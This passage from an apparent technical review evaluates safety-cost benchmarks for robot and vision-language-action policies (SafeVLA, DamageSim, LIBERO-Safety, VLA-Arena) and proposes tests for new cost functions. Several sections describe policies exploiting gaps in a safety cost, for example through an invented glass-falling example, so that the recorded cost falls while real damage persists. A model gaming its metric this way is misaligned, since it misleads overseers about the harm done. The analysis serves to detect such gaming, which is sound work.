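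All of these inferences depend on the forbidden behaviour having some benefit for the task. Knocking over a glass can save time, so a detour around it is evidence that the person wants to avoid knocking it over. Squeezing an egg harder usually has no benefit, so a person holding it with 5 N doesn't show whether it would break at 10 N or at 40 N. To learn that limit, the robot needs a damage model or some labelled examples of broken eggs.

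## Checking whether a low cost means less damage

A safety cost is only a substitute for damage, so a policy with a low cost can still break things. There are three possible reasons:

- the rule misses a harm, as a contact test does when the robot bumps a table and a glass falls over;
- the simulator gets the physics wrong, for example by reporting 15 N when the real gripper would press with 25 N;
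- the policy exploits a gap in the rule or the simulator, because training favours anything that lowers the recorded cost.

Exploitation is the hardest to notice, because training can widen a small gap between the cost and the actual damage. In this invented example, the cost counts a fallen glass only if the robot was touching it. The numbers are per 100 episodes.

| | Before training | After training |
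|---|---|---|
| Glasses that fall while the robot touches them | 95 | 5 |
| Glasses that fall after a bump to the table | 5 | 40 |
| Recorded cost | 95 | 5 |
| All fallen glasses | 100 | 45 |
| Share the cost misses | 5% | 89% |

The recorded cost falls by 95%, but the number of fallen glasses falls by only 55%. A designer who checked the rule only before training would have concluded that it detects nearly every fallen glass.

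Robot learning has documented cases of harms that safety methods miss, such as collisions involving parts of the arm that the AEGIS filter does not protect. The best example of exploitation is a robot that learned to drop its plate after training on a reward with no damage term, in one of the tasks that Balaji and colleagues used. Documented cases of a robot exploiting an error in a safety cost are harder to find, partly because most benchmarks test ready-made models that never trained against the cost. SafeVLA's policy did train against its cost, so exploitation is a greater concern there.

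### Simulated and measured forces

There is little direct evidence on how well the simulated contact forces in these benchmarks match real ones. Balaji and colleagues did not compare DamageSim's forces with measured ones. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the physics engine in *LIBERO-Safety*, their benchmark for robot arms working around obstacles and people, only approximates contact, friction and the deformation of soft objects.

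The tofu experiments by Ikemura and colleagues come closest to comparing simulated stress with a physical measurement. The policy trained with the curriculum squeezed harder than the one trained without it, both in simulation and in reality. But the simulated stress in tofu was only 18% higher, while the real foam cube lost more than twice as much water. Foam and tofu are different materials, so the two differences need not be the same size.

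A correct ranking is enough for choosing between two policies, but not for setting a force limit. If a simulator underestimates every force by 30%, the gentler policy still looks gentler. But a policy that learns to stay just below 20 N in that simulator will press with up to 29 N on a real object, which could crack an egg that breaks at 25 N.

### SafeVLA on rules it was not trained on

Zhang and colleagues tested whether SafeVLA's policy had learned anything beyond its five training rules. They asked GPT-4 to look for other unsafe behaviour in recorded episodes and chose five new rules from the results. The policy's total cost under the new rules was 0.530, compared with 11.140 for FLaRe, the version trained only for task success. For each new rule, the last column gives the share of violations that the original rules also flagged.

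| New rule | FLaRe | Safety-trained | Reduction | Overlap with original rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misusing electrical appliances | 0.351 | 0.015 | 96% | 99.5% |
| Spinning or rocking without progress | 5.362 | 0.240 | 96% | 95.3% |
| Getting stuck in or hitting doorways | 1.548 | 0.065 | 96% | 99.2% |
| Making an object fall | 0.679 | 0.185 | 73% | 96.7% |
| Hitting a wall | 0.210 | 0.025 | 88% | 100% |
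| Total as published | 11.140 | 0.530 | 95% | |

FLaRe's five costs add up to only 8.150, so either the reported total or one of the parts is wrong. The reduction is still 93% with the smaller total.

The overlap is a more serious problem, because training had already penalized nearly all of these violations under the original rules. A policy that had learned only to obey the original rules would also do very well on the new ones. The wall rule can't provide any evidence of generalisation, because every violation of it also violated an original rule.

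The informative violations are the ones that the original rules missed. If the published overlap applies to FLaRe, they account for only about 0.29 of its cost, mostly from spinning and rocking. The safety-trained policy's total cost of 0.530 could include nearly all of that 0.29, so the policy could have reached this total with almost no improvement on harms outside its training. Zhang and colleagues give only one overlap figure per rule. Reporting the cost of the missed violations separately for each policy would show whether safety training reduced them. It would also help detect exploitation, because a policy that had found a gap in the original rules would have a lower overlap than FLaRe.

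Of the five rules, the one about falling objects is the closest to physical damage, and its cost fell the least. Spinning on the spot makes up about two thirds of FLaRe's itemised cost but usually breaks nothing. The 73% reduction is therefore a better summary than the 95% reduction for someone worried about breakage.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the policy in DivScene, which has 81 types of simulated scene that differ from the training homes. The policy's average cost was 1.0, compared with 10.5 for FLaRe, and its success rate was similar (39%, compared with 37% for FLaRe). This is stronger evidence of generalisation, but only to new places, not to new kinds of harm.

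### Success and safe success

Balaji and colleagues tested GR00T, a vision-language-action model from Nvidia, on eight household tasks without further training. The table shows six of them. Average health is the mean health of the objects and the robot during an episode.

| Task | Completed | Completed safely | Average health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave door | 92% | 4% | 34 |
| Turn on a microwave | 92% | 12% | 41 |
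| Open a single door | 92% | 32% | 51 |
| Ignite wood | 60% | 0% | 8 |
| Pick up a scrubbing brush | 28% | 8% | 85 |
| Move food from the counter to a microwave | 20% | 20% | 29 |

The paper reports 30 episodes per task, but every rate is a multiple of 4%, which fits 25 episodes. If there were 25, GR00T opened the microwave in 23 of them and did so safely in one.

In this test, any damage event, however small, made an episode unsafe. That strictness can't explain the microwave result, because an average health of 34 means severe damage by DamageSim's standards. The thresholds might explain part of it, because the simulated microwave starts to lose health at 100 N and a real one may withstand more. Repeating the test with all the thresholds doubled would show how much the 4% depends on them.

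GR00T failed in 80% of episodes, though the last row of the table looks the safest because every completed episode was safe. If the safe episodes kept a health of 100, the failed ones averaged about 12, so the robot did most of its damage while failing. A safe success rate doesn't distinguish such failures from harmless ones.

Lyu and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting four outcomes. They tested four models in 66 simulated scenarios: OpenVLA-oft, a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA; RDT and DP, which generate actions with diffusion models; and ACT, which learns by copying demonstrations.

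| Model | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-oft | 42% | 6% | 37% | 15% | 0.18 |
| RDT | 30% | 10% | 34% | 26% | 0.29 |
| DP | 24% | 10% | 34% | 32% | 0.34 |
| ACT | 20% | 12% | 31% | 37% | 0.39 |

The share of successful episodes that were unsafe ranges from 12.5% for OpenVLA-oft to 37.5% for ACT. However, most unsafe episodes were failures. Of every 100 ACT episodes, 49 were unsafe, and 37 of those 49 were failures, so counting only unsafe successes would have missed about three quarters of ACT's unsafe episodes.

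Lyu and colleagues conclude that more capable models tend to be safer, and all four models fit this pattern. GR00T and another model, π0, also fit it on four of Balaji and colleagues' tasks. GR00T completed 73% of episodes and 18% safely, while π0 completed 17.5% and none safely.

The average cost ranks the four models in the same order as their share of unsafe episodes. This agreement doesn't show that the cost measures danger correctly, because both numbers are calculated from the same safety margins. If the minimum distance from a hot pan is wrong, both are wrong. Checking the cost requires evidence that doesn't depend on the margins, such as a person's judgement or whether objects broke.

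### Different definitions of safe

Safe success rates from different studies are not directly comparable, because each study has its own definition.

| Study | When an episode counts as safe |
|---|---|
| Balaji and colleagues, trained policies | Every object's health stays above 95 |
| Balaji and colleagues, GR00T | No damage event occurs |
| Lyu and colleagues | No safety margin falls below 0 |
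| Cui and colleagues | No forbidden contact occurs and no force exceeds its limit |

Suppose a gripper brushes a wine bottle on its way to a cup and the bottle loses 2 points of health. The episode is safe by the first definition and unsafe by the second. It is unsafe by the third if the scenario sets a minimum clearance around the bottle, and by the fourth if the designer has listed the bottle as an object the robot must not touch.

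If the gripper instead passes 1 cm from the bottle without touching it, the episode is safe under both of Balaji and colleagues' definitions but may not be under Lyu and colleagues' definition. The results can differ without either being wrong, because Balaji and colleagues' definitions are about damage and Lyu and colleagues' is about risk.

### LIBERO-Safety: contacts and forces

In LIBERO-Safety, the designer lists the constraints for each scene. The simulator can check for three events:

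- the robot touches a named object, such as a perfume bottle;
- two named objects touch, such as a bowl the robot is carrying and the bottle;
- either finger of the gripper presses on a named object, such as a person's hand, with more than a set force.

Any violation ends the episode and counts as a failure, so the success rate is already a safe success rate. But the rules cover only what the designer names, so an unnamed glass can fall without affecting the score. Even a light touch on a named bottle ends the episode. Because the episode stops at the first violation, the score also doesn't show how much damage would have followed.

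Cui and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations. The best overall, π0.5, succeeded in 35% to 89% of episodes, depending on task type and difficulty. They also tested π0.5 with less suitable training.

| Training of π0.5 | Success | Collision | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training for these tasks | 0.7% | 75.7% | 23.6% |
| Demonstrations without obstacles | 18.7% | 60.3% | 21.0% |
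| 50 collision-free demonstrations per task | 48.9% | 12.7% | 38.4% |
| 500 collision-free demonstrations per task | 51.3% | 10.0% | 38.7% |

The last two rows cover tasks in which the robot must avoid unfamiliar objects in a person's hand. The paper does not specify which tasks the first two rows cover, so the comparison between the two halves of the table is only approximate. Still, the robot collided in most episodes after practising the task without obstacles.

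Ten times as many demonstrations made only a small difference to π0.5 but reduced the collision rate of another model, OpenVLA-OFT, from 20.0% to 11.7%.

After training, most failures did not involve a collision. Cui and colleagues observed robots that hesitated or moved back and forth until time ran out, and robots that carefully picked up the wrong object. A motion planner with full knowledge of the scene succeeded without a collision in 87% of episodes, so most of the tasks were possible.

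Success rates can also stay almost constant while safety gets worse. When Cui and colleagues rearranged the objects on the table, π0.5's success rate fell only from 58.0% to 56.3%, but its collision rate rose from 2.7% to 6.3%.

### VLA-Arena: low cost without success

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VLA-Arena*, a benchmark of 170 simulated tasks, report cost and success separately. Their safety tasks cover five types of hazard:

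- fragile obstacles that stand still;
- obstacles that move;
- dangerous tools, such as knives, that the robot must hold by the handle;
- hazards near the robot's path, such as a lit candle;
- containers whose contents the robot must not spill.

The table shows the results for the hardest tasks with stationary obstacles, in which two of them stand in the workspace.

| Model | Success | Cumulative cost |
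|---|---|---|
| π0 | 32% | 28.1 |
| π0-FAST | 20% | 6.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 20% | 49.0 |
| UniVLA | 18% | 60.6 |
| OpenVLA | 0% | 38.2 |
| SmolVLA | 0% | 2.6 |

SmolVLA had the lowest cost, so it would come first in a ranking by cost alone, even though it never completed the task. A drop in a single policy's cost also doesn't show that the robot has become more careful. When Zhang and colleagues scrambled the word order of SafeVLA's instructions, its cost fell from 1.85 to 1.29, but its success rate also fell from 86.5% to 19.5%.

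Zhang, Li and colleagues describe their results as a trade-off between safety and performance because no model did well on both. That seems too strong for the tasks in the table, where more successful models do not consistently have higher costs. Because average success and average cost are reported separately, readers also can't tell whether π0 hit the obstacles in the episodes it completed or in those it failed. Sorting the episodes into Lyu and colleagues' four outcomes would show this.

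### Tests on real robots

Balaji and colleagues' hardware test has the most useful numbers. It compared the policy trained without damage information to the one trained on filtered demonstrations, in 10 trials each for shelving a cereal box and pouring water. The observers counted a trial as unsafe if, for example, the robot toppled a fragile object or spilled water on a laptop. The published percentages imply these counts.

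| Outcome | No damage information | Filtered for damage |
|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 1 | 13 |
| Unsafe success | 13 | 2 |
| Safe failure | 4 | 4 |
| Unsafe failure | 2 | 1 |
| All unsafe trials | 15 of 20 (75%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |

Twenty trials are enough to detect a difference this large. If the two policies were equally safe, a gap this large would occur by chance about once in 3,000 experiments. The rates themselves are still uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 51% to 91% for the first policy and 3% to 38% for the second.

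Such a sample gives little information about rare accidents. A policy that breaks nothing in 20 trials could still have an accident rate of up to 14%, at the same level of confidence. To show that the rate is below 1%, the robot would need about 300 trials in a row without an accident.

The test also doesn't check DamageSim's numbers, but Balaji and colleagues could do so by replaying all 40 existing trials in the simulator and seeing whether it assigns more damage to the 18 unsafe trials than to the other 22.

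Zhang and colleagues ran a much smaller test of SafeVLA. They deployed a policy for picking up objects on a two-armed robot and reported that it avoided obstacles as it had in simulation. The robot received estimated object positions instead of camera images. They published videos but no number of trials and no comparison with FLaRe. The test is evidence that the approach can work on a real robot, but not of how often it works or whether safety training reduced damage.

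Cui and colleagues describe one real case with a fragile bottle between a bowl and a plate. Controlled by the π0 model without a filter, the robot knocked the bottle over on its way to the plate. When a filter corrected several planned actions at once to keep the robot away from obstacles, the robot went around the bottle and completed the task. This is a useful demonstration of the filter, but one case can't establish an accident rate.

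### How to test a new cost function

A designer can check a new cost function before using it to compare policies. The sample sizes below are suggestions, and the egg results are invented.

**1. Staged accidents and harmless look-alikes.** A tester can script the simulated robot to cause each accident that the cost should detect, then repeat the movement with a small change that makes it harmless.

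| Accident | Harmless look-alike |
|---|---|
| The robot bumps a table and a glass falls | The glass wobbles and stays up |
| The gripper cracks an egg | The gripper holds an egg firmly |
| The arm sweeps a vase off a shelf | The arm sweeps a cushion off a sofa |
| Water reaches a laptop | Water fills a cup beside the laptop |
| The robot pulls down a plate | A person takes the plate away |

A test should include at least 60 versions of each accident, with different objects and positions. If the cost function detects all 60, it probably misses fewer than 5% of similar accidents. Testing harmless events that resemble accidents is just as important, because a function that penalizes every contact would detect every cracked egg but also penalize safe handling.

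Good tests of SafeVLA's object rules would include a fragile object standing alone and a hot stove that the robot touches but does not move, because the pseudocode probably doesn't cover either case.

**2. Comparing the cost with human judgement** involves showing people 200 pairs of recorded episodes, asking which episode in each pair did more damage, and counting how often they pick the one with the higher cost. Guessing would match their choices in 50% of pairs. Two people should judge each pair independently, because their level of agreement indicates how well the cost could reasonably do. Half of the pairs should compare different kinds of harm, such as a scuffed wall and a broken cup, to test the severity weights. Testing a simple count of collisions on the same pairs is also useful, because if the new cost does no better, its extra complexity has no clear benefit.

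**3. Breaking real objects** People watching a video can't see how close an egg came to cracking, but a designer can measure how much force real eggs withstand. For example, if the simulated egg cracks at 35 N, the designer could squeeze 40 supermarket eggs, ten at each of four forces measured with a force sensor, to check whether real eggs crack near 35 N.

| Force per finger | Simulated eggs cracked | Real eggs cracked |
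|---|---|---|
| 20 N | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 30 N | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 40 N | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 50 N | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

A policy trained on this cost could learn to apply 34 N, although perhaps half of the real eggs would crack at that force. Lowering the simulated threshold to about 25 N would leave a larger safety margin. The designer should also compare the forces that the real and simulated grippers apply under the same command, since a correct threshold helps little if the simulator miscalculates the force.

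**4. Checking again after training.** The designer can have people look for damage in 300 episodes in which the trained policy had a cost of 0. If they find none, the true rate of visible damage in such episodes is probably below 1%. The same check on episodes from before training provides a comparison. If the cost misses a larger share of accidents after training, the policy may have learned behavior that causes damage the cost doesn't detect. The designer can then add the missed accidents to the staged tests, correct the cost and train the policy again.
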